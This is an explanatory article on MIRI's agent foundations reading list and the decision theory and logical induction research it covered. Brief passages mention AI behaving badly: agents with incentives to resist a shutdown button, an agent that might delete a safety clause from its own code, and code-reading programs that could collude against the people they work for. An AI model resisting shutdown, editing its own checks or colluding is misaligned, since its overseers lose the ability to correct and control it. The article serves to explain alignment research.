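# The MIRI Research Guide: Nate Soares's agent foundations reading list and its retirement

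## What the guide asked newcomers to study

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, the problem of building advanced artificial intelligence that acts as people intend. It began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and changed its name in 2013. *A Guide to MIRI's Research*, published in November 2014 by Nate Soares, who had become a full-time researcher at MIRI that April, listed the textbooks and papers a newcomer would need to follow MIRI's research and contribute to it. The research was closer to pure mathematics than to software engineering, because MIRI held that theory should come before any attempt to build very capable systems. Its researchers asked what it means for a machine to reason, choose and change itself reliably, and they called these questions agent foundations. MIRI (2015) said that it did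 almost nothing but technical research, and that it chose researchers for their mathematics and computer science rather than for skill in forecasting or politics.

### From Helm's course list to the guide

The guide had a predecessor in *Course recommendations for Friendliness researchers*, which Louie Helm of MIRI had posted by mid-January 2013. It listed 22 university subjects for people who wanted to work on Friendly AI, MIRI's early name for an advanced AI that reliably has a good effect on humanity. Helm had first thought of Friendly AI as a programming problem but had come to see it as mostly a mathematical one, since nobody had yet formalised most of the theory it needed. His list still ranged beyond mathematics. It opened with cognitive science and the psychology of bias, went on through functional programming, linear algebra, numerical analysis, quantum computing and parallel computing,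 and ended with mathematical logic and category theory. Some of his reasons were guesses about future machines. He included parallel computing because the first true AIs would probably contain inefficient algorithms and need a great deal of processing power.

Soares later credited this list with starting him on the way to becoming a MIRI researcher. At the time he was a software engineer at Google with degrees in computer science and economics. In *The mechanics of my recent productivity* (2014), Soares says he studied for slightly under 500 hours between 11 August and 12 December 2013, opening seven textbooks and finishing five. He then went to a MIRI workshop, contributed to a result in mathematical logic, and was invited to become an unpaid research associate. He later judged that his first two books, on bias and on cognitive science, had little to do with MIRI's current research. While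 he was studying, other people warned him that Helm's list lacked the most relevant books, and he began reading books outside it. One was *Computability and Logic*, by George Boolos and colleagues, which a contact at MIRI suggested as a way into provability logic, the study of what formal systems can prove about provability. In *Book Review: Computability and Logic*, Soares called it a wonderful book that had not been very useful to him.

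When MIRI announced the guide on 6 November 2014, it said that the guide replaced Helm's list and would get regular updates. Soares explained that he thought Helm had listed whatever seemed useful or somewhat relevant to Friendly AI, while he wanted only what a person directly needed to understand MIRI's research at the time. He also added the research papers themselves, in roughly the order to read them, which Helm had not attempted.

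Under the narrower test, Soares dropped cognitive science, functional programming, algorithms, numerical analysis, quantum computing, parallel computing and machine learning. *Computability and Logic* had taught him little, but it replaced three separate texts on logic and computation as the standard introduction for people with less background. E. T. Jaynes's *Probability Theory* and a book on probabilistic graphical models by Daphne Koller and Nir Friedman replaced Helm's probability texts. Soares had stopped reading Helm's model theory textbook partway through, and at first he assigned only its opening two chapters. Soon afterwards he replaced it on MIRI's site with Herbert Enderton's gentler introduction to logic, calling the model theory textbook "unnecessarily brutal for our purposes".

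The first version of the guide contained no textbook on artificial intelligence. A reader who was writing general AI code in his spare time immediately objected that the standard one, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, belonged among the basics. He argued that real programs have to simplify, and that a theory of safe AI is useless if the simplifications break its security assumptions. Soares replied that this knowledge was useful context but not a prerequisite, because MIRI's open problems were still too far from any implementation. Within weeks he had restored the book near the bottom of the list. The revised guide includes both artificial intelligence and machine learning among the basics.

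### The basics and VNM rationality

The guide has four parts. The first covers the basics, which were originally set theory, computability and logic, probability theory, and inference with probabilistic models. The second covers six research subjects, each with its papers. The third lists optional mathematics that Soares described as generally useful but unnecessary for understanding the research: discrete mathematics, linear algebra, type theory, category theory, topology, complexity theory and program verification. Several of Helm's subjects remained only as optional reading in this part. The fourth lists books on why anyone should do such work, beginning with Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Soares told readers to skip what they knew, drop any textbook they disliked and change subject if one bored them.

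One concept in the basics runs through all six research subjects. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern considered an agent that chooses between lotteries, meaning gambles with known probabilities for each outcome, and they imposed four conditions on its preferences:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
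- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, there is some probability p at which it is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability p and C with probability 1 − p.
- Independence: its preference between two lotteries stays the same when both are mixed, in equal proportion, with a third.

An agent that meets these conditions acts as if it assigned a number u(x) to every outcome x and always chose the lottery with the highest expected value of u. Such an agent is called VNM-rational, and u is its utility function. Multiplying u by a positive number or adding a constant changes none of the agent's choices, so the theorem does not fix a scale for u. Utility functions therefore have no common unit, which makes it hard to combine several into one, and the guide lists papers on this problem.

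Soares relied on the framework because he knew of none more expressive for describing the behaviour of very powerful agents. It lets researchers make claims about an agent whose inner workings are unknown. He gave two of Bostrom's theses as examples. One is that high intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal. The other is that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same means, such as acquiring resources and staying in operation.

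Soares was less sure that VNM rationality would last. He mentioned in the 2014 text that many people expected to have to abandon it to build Friendly agents, and when a surprised reader asked why, he gave five reasons and graded them. He accepted one as valid, that many people think it sane to discuss utility functions with no upper limit, which violate continuity. He found another plausible, that VNM-rational agents might be impossible to make correctable. He rated the other three as dubious, beside the point or wishful. The reader disputed the objection about continuity, arguing that if some of an agent's preferences are always outweighed by the slightest chance of satisfying more important ones, the agent does best to forget them and spend its computation on the important ones, and the preferences that remain satisfy continuity. Soares did not give up the objection. He was still confused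 about "Pascal's mugging", a puzzle in which a tiny probability of an enormous payoff outweighs every other consideration, and he put the chance that VNM rationality would prove inadequate at about 15%, a figure he expected to change considerably.

### The revision of 2015

In 2014 Soares conceded that the guide described the research subjects without arguing for them. MIRI was still writing the papers that would make those arguments and had released only the one on corrigibility, an AI system's cooperation with attempts to correct it or shut it down. Once the rest were written, he rebuilt the guide around them. He reordered the subjects, explained most of them at greater length, and placed an overview paper before the other research papers on each subject.

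| Order in the revised guide | Place and name in November 2014 | Central question |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic world-models | Sixth, as "naturalized induction" | How can an agent learn about a world that contains it? |
| Decision theory | Fourth | What would have happened if the agent had acted otherwise? |
| Logical uncertainty | Third | How should one reason about consequences one has not worked out? |
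| Vingean reflection | Second, as "tiling agents" | How can an agent trust a more intelligent successor? |
| Corrigibility | First | How can an agent be built that accepts correction? |
| Value learning | Fifth | How can a system learn what people want? |

The new order matches that of *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, in which Soares and Benja Fallenstein justified MIRI's choice of problems. The revised introduction names three challenges: making a system reliable, making it tolerant of its designers' errors, and having it learn beneficial goals. The first four subjects fall under the first challenge, corrigibility under the second, and value learning under the third. Reliability received the most space because, according to the agenda, it raised the most questions that researchers could work on at the time.

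Realistic world-models gained most from the change, moving from a single recommended reading at the end of the list to a full treatment at the front. Soares asks the reader to suppose that only diamond has value, and then to work out how much diamond there is in a universe modeled by a given computer program. An agent built to look for carbon atoms might find none once its model of physics describes only protons and neutrons, even though the world hasn't changed.

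The test case for corrigibility is a shutdown button. The designer must build an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button and has no incentive to cause or prevent the press.

Value learning starts from a training set that labels scenes of happy people "good" and scenes of sad people "bad". The simplest rule that fits this data may be that people like smiling, human-shaped things, and a system that learned this rule might build tiny animatronic figures.

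Soares also replaced much of the vocabulary. The opening sentence in 2014 was about "Friendly AI theory", while the revised one is about smarter-than-human AI with a positive impact. He had written that many expected to abandon VNM rationality to construct "Friendly agents", and he changed this to "some" and "reliable intelligent agents". "Tiling agents", which build successors like themselves, became "Vingean reflection", after Vernor Vinge, who had observed that people generally can't predict exactly what a more intelligent agent will do. Readers outside MIRI's circle needed less prior sympathy to accept the plainer wording.

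A further note in September 2016 stated that the guide covered only the agent foundations agenda and that MIRI now had a second agenda focused on machine learning. The guide added statistics to the basics for that second agenda. Later changes were minor. *Book Review: Mathematics for Computer Science* (2017) proposed replacing Kenneth Rosen's *Discrete Mathematics and Its Applications* with the book it reviewed, which the guide now recommends. A 19-book copy of the list on Goodreads still includes Rosen's book.

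### The list as a way into research

In 2014 Soares wrote that perhaps the shortest path to a job at MIRI was to study the materials, attend a few of the local workshops called MIRIx, then attend one or two of MIRI's own workshops and show an ability to contribute. He had taken a similar path himself. The revised guide suggested either attending a workshop or making independent progress on an open problem and posting it to a research forum. It warned that workshops were infrequent and had few places. Few jobs were available by either route, and in November 2014 MIRI had three full-time researchers working on these problems.

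There is no record of how many people worked through the list or what became of them. The evidence consists of individual reports by people who chose to write about their studies, and these do not measure how well the list worked. Soares's own case is the most favourable, and he offered it as a single data point. He had a strong grounding in computer science before he began, and he noted that he succeeded partly by signalling his competence and drive to the right people.

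On 11 September 2021 Aryeh Englander asked on the forum LessWrong whether the reading list was up to date. Scott Garrabrant, a MIRI researcher, answered that it had hardly changed since before he joined in 2015 and that he had read basically none of the books. He still defended the reasoning he saw behind it. He argued that anyone who wants a philosophically solid understanding of something should start with mathematics, and that breadth and foundations matter most in a field with no settled methods yet. He added that logic, probability, optimisation and algorithms deserve extra attention from people who want to understand how minds work. He stood by this advice only for people who had that goal for its own sake, and said he would give them the same advice if MIRI switched to fighting global poverty. He wrote that anyone planning to spend two years on the mathematics and then ask MIRI for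 a job should talk to someone at MIRI first. Vanessa Kosoy, answering the same question, recommended different material for her own research programme, including a textbook on bandit algorithms (methods for learning by trial which option pays best) and functional analysis, which is not among the guide's subjects.

By then the route had become harder to follow for reasons unrelated to the books. MIRI had stopped holding the research workshops that had brought Soares in, and it published less of its work. *Challenges with Breaking into MIRI-Style Research* describes the field as much harder to enter than machine learning safety research. It also describes it as riskier, because a person who fails at machine learning safety can take many of the same skills to a well-paid job in industry, while knowledge of agent foundations has few other uses. That objection applies less to the guide's introductory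 textbooks, which teach ordinary mathematics, and people kept using them after the research papers had become dated. Udell (2022), in *Math Upskilling Notes*, drew on "the old MIRI research guide" among other lists and wrote up books on set theory, linear algebra and probability.

The most critical account comes from Alex Turner, who began reviewing his reading on LessWrong in 2018 under the name TurnTrout. He introduced the series, *Becoming Stronger*, as his journey through the MIRI research guide. In 2022, looking back on his doctorate in alignment, he listed "catching up" to other thinkers first among his mistakes. He had studied prerequisites partly because he felt in debt until he knew as much as the people he admired, and partly because a clear list of subjects kept him from feeling adrift. When a colleague suggested in 2019 that he draw up a picture of the whole alignment problem,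 he preferred to keep reading papers. He was still glad of the mathematics he had learned. His reviews include several of the guide's books, among them *Computability and Logic* and the Russell and Norvig textbook, but of the three subjects he named as examples of catching up, analysis and geometry are not on Soares's list, and topology is only optional.

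## Decision theory: how an agent inside the world should choose

The guide's account of decision theory begins with a computer program that represents a universe. Soares put an agent inside it as a subroutine. The agent returns one of three actions, and the universe turns each action into a low, medium or high outcome. The agent prefers higher outcomes, so it picks the action listed for the high outcome in its own model of the world.

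| Action | Outcome in the agent's model | Outcome in the universe |
|---|---|---|
| One | Low | Low |
| Two | High | Medium |
| Three | Medium | High |

The agent looks up the high outcome, finds Two, returns Two and gets the medium outcome. The right-hand column shows that Three was the better choice. Soares asked for a general procedure that would find the best action for any universe, agent, set of actions and set of preferences. He wrote that nobody knew of one, even one that could use unlimited computing power.

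Trying each action in turn doesn't work, because the agent is a fixed program that returns Two on every run. "The agent returns Three" contradicts the code, much as a wrong sum contradicts arithmetic. Asking what would follow from it requires a counterfactual, a version of the universe in which the agent does something it does not in fact do, and the code does not determine what else should change in that version. Replacing the agent with Three works here because the universe runs the agent only once. If another part of the universe ran the same code to predict the agent, the reader would have to decide whether that part should also return Three.

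Demski and Garrabrant point out in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that a person who swaps one agent for another has already divided the world into an agent and an environment with a hole where the agent fits, "which is most of the work". An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about, so it has to find that division itself. The rival decision theories are different rules for constructing the counterfactual, meaning what would happen if the agent chose differently.

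### Two copies of one program

Under evidential decision theory, an agent rates an action by the utility it would expect on learning that it had taken that action. An agent that knows its own code gives probability zero to every action but one, and conditioning on any of the others means dividing zero by zero. Adding some randomness makes the calculation possible, but the agent can still rate actions wrongly. Suppose an agent would take its best action only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. Learning that it had taken that action would then be evidence of damage, so it might rate the action poorly.

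Causal decision theory, the academic standard, avoids this. The agent draws a graph of what causes what, sets its own action directly, and changes only what that action causes. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) used a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical deterministic programs to show where they thought this method goes wrong. Each program knows the other is identical, and they cannot communicate. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the program choosing the row.

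| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Neither copy's choice affects the other's, so a causal agent treats the chance that its copy cooperates as a fixed number p. Cooperating then yields 2p on average, and defecting yields 2p + 1. Defecting is better by one point whatever p is, so both copies defect and each gets 1, when each would have got 2 if both had cooperated.

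Soares and Fallenstein objected that the calculation includes cases that cannot happen. Identical programs give identical outputs, so either both cooperate and get 2 each, or both defect and get 1 each. Even if the opponent matches the agent's action only 90% of the time, cooperating yields 1.8 on average and defecting yields 1.2.

Many decision theorists accept the causal verdict because, they argue, the agent can't control its copy's choice and gains a point by defecting whatever the copy does. They disagree with MIRI partly because the two sides ask different questions. Causal theorists ask which act is best given everything the act cannot influence, while MIRI asked which program one should write for an agent that will meet its own copy. Causal decision theory gives MIRI's answer if the agent chooses before it is copied, because a causal agent that expects to be copied would rewrite itself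 to cooperate.

Soares and Fallenstein argued that if the fault were left for the machine to repair, the repair would be incomplete. In their example, a researcher has an agent's original source code and can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher will release it only if confident that the agent will pay. The agent first has a chance to rewrite itself so that it would never pay. But the researcher bases the prediction on the original code, so the rewrite has no causal effect on it. A causal agent therefore sees no benefit in the change, remains willing to pay, and gets the demand.

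### Updateless decision theory

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009. An agent that follows it chooses a policy, meaning a complete rule for what to do after each possible observation, and chooses it by the beliefs it held before observing anything. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, write the rule in this form:

π* = the policy π that maximises E[u | the agent's policy is π]

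Here u is utility and E is the average under the agent's prior beliefs. Unlike causal decision theory, this theory ranks whole policies instead of single actions, and it treats the choice as fixing the output of an algorithm wherever that algorithm runs. In the dilemma between copies, the agent therefore compares a world in which both cooperate with one in which both defect, and it cooperates.

The counterfactual mugging puzzle illustrates choosing before observing. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. When the coin lands heads, causal and evidential agents keep their $10, since paying would gain them nothing. A UDT agent pays, because before the toss a policy of paying had an expected value of $45 (half of $100 minus half of $10), while refusing was worth nothing.

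Soares wrote in the guide that UDT addressed many of the older theories' shortcomings, and he recommended a paper by Daniel Hintze on its dominance over other known theories. He also wrote that UDT was "by no means a solution" and listed papers on its failures. In one failure, predicting well puts the agent at a disadvantage. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10, and each receives their own number in dollars if the two numbers sum to 10 or less, and nothing otherwise. A human playing against a UDT agent, knowing only that such agents predict well, writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1. Demski and Garrabrant describe a more basic limit, which is that UDT makes sense only if the agent's earlier self could foresee every situation it might meet, and an agent smaller than its world cannot do this.

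### Spurious proofs

Vladimir Slepnev made UDT precise for the simple case of an agent that knows its own source code and that of its universe. The agent looks for proofs of statements such as "if I take this action, I get this much", and takes the action with the highest proven payoff. Such an agent can choose wrongly even between a $5 note and a $10 note.

The failure depends on a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Let PA be Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, and write PA ⊢ φ for "PA proves φ". Let □φ be the arithmetical sentence stating that a proof of φ exists in PA. Löb's theorem is then:

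If PA ⊢ (□φ → φ), then PA ⊢ φ.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves "if φ is provable in PA, then φ" only for sentences φ that it already proves. The theorem also holds for stronger systems that include PA, so even a sound system of this kind cannot prove the corresponding statement for every sentence.

Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that searches for a proof that taking the 5 yields more than taking the 10. If it finds one it takes the 5, and otherwise it takes the 10. Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the 5 it gets 5, and if it takes the 10 it gets 0". The trouble then arises as follows:

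1. Suppose PA proves P. A long enough search finds the proof, and since 5 is more than 0, the agent takes the 5.
2. The agent gets 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. "The agent takes the 10" is now false. In logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true whatever follows it, so the second half of P is true as well.
4. Hence if P is provable, P is true. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, so PA ⊢ (□P → P).
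5. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ P. The agent finds the proof and takes the 5.

The agent has made no logical mistake. It takes the 5 because it proved that taking the 10 would yield nothing, and that statement is true only because it takes the 5. More computing time does not help, because the agent finds the proof only if it searches long enough.

An agent could find such a proof by accident. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), Slepnev supposes that the universe performs a long calculation before paying out the 10. A genuine proof about the 10 has to work through that calculation, while the spurious proof can skip it, so an agent that tries short proofs first may find the spurious one. Uncertainty does not reliably prevent this. Demski and Garrabrant note that an agent 95% sure of its situation can make the same mistake when reasoning about the case it considers 95%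 likely.

Vladimir Nesov suggested a patch that became known as "playing chicken with the universe". Before it compares payoffs, the agent checks whether it can prove that it will not take some action. If it can, it takes that action at once. This would make the proof's conclusion false, so if PA proves only truths, no such proof exists. The agent therefore never proves that it will leave the 10, and without that step it cannot derive the empty claim that the 10 yields 0.

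In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) showed that for a class of simple agents that know the order of their own proof search, only a strategy of this kind guarantees the best action. He did not find the result reassuring, because the agent protects itself by deliberately undermining its self-knowledge and might delete the clause if it could edit its own code, and because the method does not extend cleanly to agents that reason with probabilities.

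The patch also does not give Soares what he originally wanted, a procedure that could judge any agent, not only itself. Soares and Fallenstein describe a procedure that goes through the outcomes from best to worst and returns the first action that provably leads to one of them. Applied to the universe program, it can prove that the agent does not return One. "If the agent returns One, the outcome is high" is then vacuously true, so the procedure recommends One, the worst of the three actions.

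### FairBot and cooperation by proof

Löb's theorem is also useful in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma between two programs that can read each other's source code. The simplest program that can safely cooperate is CliqueBot, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that CliqueBot would therefore defect against a copy of itself with one added comment. Simulating the opponent also fails, because two programs that simulate each other never finish.

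In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) studied FairBot, a program that cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. If PA proves only truths, no opponent can defect against a cooperating FairBot. It is less obvious what two FairBots do against each other, since mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. Slepnev had already found the answer. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first".

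1. By the definition of FairBot, PA ⊢ (□A → B) and PA ⊢ (□B → A).
2. Together these give PA ⊢ (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B).
3. A proof of "A and B" contains a proof of each, so PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B).
4. Joining these steps gives PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
5. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ A ∧ B. Both programs find the proof, and both cooperate.

FairBots written in different programming languages cooperate, and so do some that use different formal systems, because the argument doesn't assume that the two programs are written alike.

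FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone. Barasz and colleagues thought this was a waste, since FairBot could defect without being punished. They answered the worry that this would be unkind with a deliberately silly example, in which a person with a cold may be in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a virus that "cooperates" by not mutating into something worse, and owes it no favours in return. Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against DefectBot, which always defects. For this second proof, it uses PA with an added axiom that PA is consistent.

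| Program | Against a rewritten copy of itself | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| PrudentBot | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |

FairBot and PrudentBot are examples of what Barasz and colleagues called modal agents, whose choices depend only on what they can prove about how the opponent acts towards them and towards simpler programs. Provability logic determines the outcome of every match between two modal agents, and according to the guide the calculation takes only quadratic time. PrudentBot needs its test against a third program because any modal agent that considers only how its opponent acts towards it, and that provably cooperates with FairBot, must also cooperate with CooperateBot.

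They found that no modal agent does at least as well as every other modal agent against all opponents. If two modal agents behave differently, some third one cooperates with the first and defects against the second. They answered "no, not yet" to the question of whether their results mean that rational agents would cooperate in one-shot dilemmas. Their programs rely on a perfectly reliable exchange of source code and on searches that may take impractically long.

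### Functional decision theory and the philosophers' objections

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) restates many of these ideas for philosophers. A causal agent asks what would happen if its body performed a different act. An agent that follows functional decision theory (FDT) asks what would happen if the mathematical function it computes had a different output. In that hypothetical, everything that depends on the output also changes, including other people's accurate predictions of the agent. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that selects policies, as UDT does, but their paper mostly uses single actions for simplicity.

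The main test is Newcomb's problem. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. A transparent box holds $1,000. A causal agent takes both boxes because their contents are already fixed. An agent using functional decision theory (FDT) supposes that the prediction varies with its decision. It expects $990,000 from taking only the closed box and $11,000 from taking both, so it takes only the closed box. Evidential agents usually do the same, but they also refuse harmless pleasures that are merely correlated with disease. An FDT agent accepts those pleasures because whether it has the disease does not depend on a prediction of its choice.

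The main objections come from causal decision theorists, and several are older than FDT. James Joyce argued that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrational people, so the wealth of those who take one box doesn't prove that their choice was rational. Yudkowsky and Soares replied that this explains the success of a theory already known to be bad elsewhere, but begs the question against a new one. Allan Gibbard, William Harper and David Lewis complained that such problems punish agents for being rational. Yudkowsky and Soares answered that the predictor responds only to what agents will choose, whatever their reasons. They claimed that FDT's advantage holds across all "fair" problems, those in which payoffs depend only on behaviour, but conceded that they could not yet define fairness precisely, so the scope of the claim is unclear.

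FDT's advice can also look absurd once the agent knows what has happened. Suppose a blackmailer threatens $1,000,000 of damage unless she receives $1,000, and sends her threat only to people she predicts will pay. Even if she wrongly predicts this 0.09% of the time, an FDT agent refuses, because refusing loses $900 on average and paying loses $1,000. It refuses even after receiving the threat, when it knows that she predicted wrongly and that refusing will lead to the $1,000,000 of damage. Yudkowsky and Soares admitted that this is odd, but defended it as the disposition that does best overall. A critic who thinks an act should be judged by its consequences from the moment of choice onward will not accept that standard.

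Yudkowsky and Soares also considered the charge that FDT agents are deluded, since they act as if they controlled mathematics and the past. They answered that a causal agent in a deterministic world is no better off, because it too imagines taking actions that it cannot take. The comparison is fair, but causal theorists have a worked-out account of how to infer causes from observation and experiment, and Yudkowsky and Soares had no equivalent for dependence on a mathematical function. They assumed a graph of such dependencies and said that how to obtain one was perhaps FDT's largest open problem.

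*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) has FDT compete directly against other theories and reports good results on classical games. Such contests cannot settle the dispute, because causal decision theorists already accept that other kinds of agent end up richer in some situations.

### What remains unsolved

The guide's central problem, how to reason about an action that one's own code rules out, is still open. Scott Garrabrant conjectured a link between the lengths of proofs and the correct counterfactuals. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a universe where action 2 yields 5, and action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not. The agent takes action 1 only if PA proves that doing so yields 10. If the agent did take action 1, PA would have proved its own consistency, which by Gödel's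 second incompleteness theorem only an inconsistent system can do. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves that action 1 yields 0. Intuitively, though, action 1 would have yielded 10, since an agent's choice does not make arithmetic inconsistent.

Recent work mostly adds assumptions to avoid the difficulty. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) drops the usual premise that other agents' policies stay fixed when one agent changes its own. Instead, an agent that considers an action it would never take concludes that it must be in a different universe. Mutual cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma can then be an equilibrium, but the result depends on which universes the theorist allows and how probable each one is.

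Demski and colleagues addressed the objection that causal agents want to rewrite themselves. They proved that a UDT agent that chooses its whole policy at once never strictly prefers to rewrite itself, provided payoffs depend only on outward behaviour. They called the result "not very satisfying" because the agent settles every later choice in advance, with a calculation too large for any realistic agent to perform. Dai's earlier version of UDT more realistically chooses one action at a time, but such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. If it is offered $10 for pressing a green button twice or $5 for pressing a red one twice, it may press red because it expects to press red the other time. The corresponding theorem for that version has to assume that such failures don't occur.

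Cooperation by proof has lasted better than the rest. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses FairBot and Löb's theorem to derive cooperation in much the same way as in 2014. But according to *Math for AI safety* (2026), nearly all possible designs for agents that can read one another's code remain unexplored, and the outcomes of some specific matches are conjectured but unproved. The same paper warns that programs able to cooperate this way could also collude against the people they work for.

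## Logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection: trusting reasoning one cannot check in full

FairBot and its relatives act only on what they can prove, but most decisions have to be made before a proof can be found. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about the consequences of what one already knows, when one has not worked them out. Soares introduced it in the guide with a black box that has one input chute and two output chutes. Inside, a Rube Goldberg machine (a needlessly complicated contraption) carries a ball from the input to one of the outputs. Someone who doesn't know which machine is in the box is environmentally uncertain, and can resolve this by learning which one it is. Someone who knows exactly which machine it is and how every part works, but lacks the time to deduce where the ball will come out, is logically uncertain and needs to do more reasoning.

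Ordinary probability theory does not allow for logical uncertainty. One of its rules is that if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies this rule to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and a perfect reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the claim is false, the reasoner must be equally sure that it is false. The theory therefore assumes logical omniscience, meaning that the reasoner already knows every consequence of what it knows.

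MIRI cared about this gap because agents face it almost everywhere. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, noted that an agent reasons under logical uncertainty whenever it considers the effects of a plan or of running a piece of software. They suggested extending probability to logically impossible cases, such as the known machine dropping the ball into the wrong chute. This raised the questions of what counts as such a case and what prior probability each should have.

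The papers in the guide give partial answers. Haim Gaifman set out the standard account of the cases in 1964, in which each case is a complete and consistent assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence of a formal language. He assumed that a reasoner who knew which case held would also know all its consequences, so his account leaves out the person staring at the machine. Marcus Hutter and colleagues defined starting probabilities with many attractive properties, but they assumed infinite computing power, and Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved that no program can even approximate those probabilities. Demski proposed probabilities that a program can approximate more and more closely. Paul Christiano took a similar approach and added some early practical considerations and a list of open problems. Soares and Fallenstein found neither of these last two proposals fully satisfactory, and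 admitted that it was unclear which properties to want.

### Logical induction

Garrabrant and four co-authors, including Soares, took a different approach in September 2016. They started from a traditional argument that people should follow the rules of probability because a bookie can sell anyone who breaks them a set of bets that is guaranteed to lose money. Avoiding every such loss is too strict a requirement, because a bookie who knows one theorem that the reasoner doesn't can also sell the reasoner a losing set of bets. They therefore required only that no efficient betting strategy could make unlimited money from the reasoner.

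Their reasoner publishes a price for every sentence each day. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents corresponds to a probability of 75%. A slow theorem prover also releases more theorems each day. Traders are programs that choose what to buy and sell based on the prices so far, and the reasoner must accept every trade at its own prices. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it needs on day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n.

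Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the prover reaches that theorem, the trader has only a limited sum at stake. Afterwards it gains 50 cents every day without risk. In general, let Dₙ be the set of theorems released by day n, and let W be any assignment of truth values that does not yet visibly contradict Dₙ. A trader exploits the prices if the set

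{value in W of everything the trader holds on day n, for all n and all such W}

has a lower bound but no upper bound. The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the prices. Garrabrant and colleagues call a reasoner that meets it a logical inductor.

Traders can profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose the prover will never settle either of two sentences, but will eventually prove that at least one is true. If shares in them sell for 20 and 30 cents, ten shares of each cost $5 in total and are worth at least $10. Trades like this push the prices towards logical consistency.

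Self-referential sentences require a restriction on the traders. Consider a sentence that is true if and only if its own price today is below 50 cents. Traders would buy it below 50 cents, because it would be true, and sell it at 50 cents or more, because it would be false. If they could switch abruptly from buying to selling, no price would satisfy them. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore required each trader's orders to change continuously with the prices, which guarantees that trading stops at some price. For a series of such sentences, the prices approach 50 cents so closely that no efficient trader can predict which side they will fall on.

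The pricing algorithm goes through all the efficient traders, gives each one a budget, and merges them into one trader in which later ones carry less weight. Each day it chooses prices at which this combined trader can gain only a tiny amount. If any individual trader could exploit the prices, the combined trader could too, so no individual trader can exploit them.

Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the outcome with digits of π too remote for any real computer to reach. Each claim that such a digit is a 7 is easy to write down but extremely slow to check. If the digits have no pattern that an efficient trader can detect, the prices of these claims settle near 10 cents, and each moves to $0 or $1 only when the claim is proved or disproved. If the prices stayed at 5 cents, a trader could buy a few shares, wait for them to resolve, and then buy more. About one in ten shares would pay $1,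 so the trader's profits would grow without limit.

The criterion has several other consequences:

- In the limit, every price converges, and the final prices obey the laws of probability, with 1 for every theorem and 0 for every contradiction.
- If an efficient program can list a series of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches 1, however long its proof is. For example, the inductor can learn that a slow program only ever outputs 0, 1 or 2 well before it can run the program on each input.
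- Among statements with prices near 80%, the share that turn out true approaches 80%, provided that this share settles down at all.
- The inductor's probabilities for statements about its own current probabilities become accurate.

Garrabrant and colleagues called their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It is extremely slow and cannot focus on a question that someone needs answered. There is also no way to compute how long to wait before trusting its prices. Suppose a program could calculate, for any provable sentence and any level below 1, a day after which the sentence's price would stay above that level. One could then decide whether any sentence is provable by searching for a proof while also checking, for levels closer and closer to 1, whether the price falls below the level after the calculated day. If the sentence is provable, the search finds a proof.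 If not, its price converges to something below 1, so the check finds a price that is too low once the level is high enough. No program can decide provability for such theories, so the waiting time cannot be computable.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter version of the work, added that how the algorithm updates its beliefs is not very transparent. It also left open whether logical inductors give sensible answers about impossible situations. Decision theory needs such answers for its counterfactuals.

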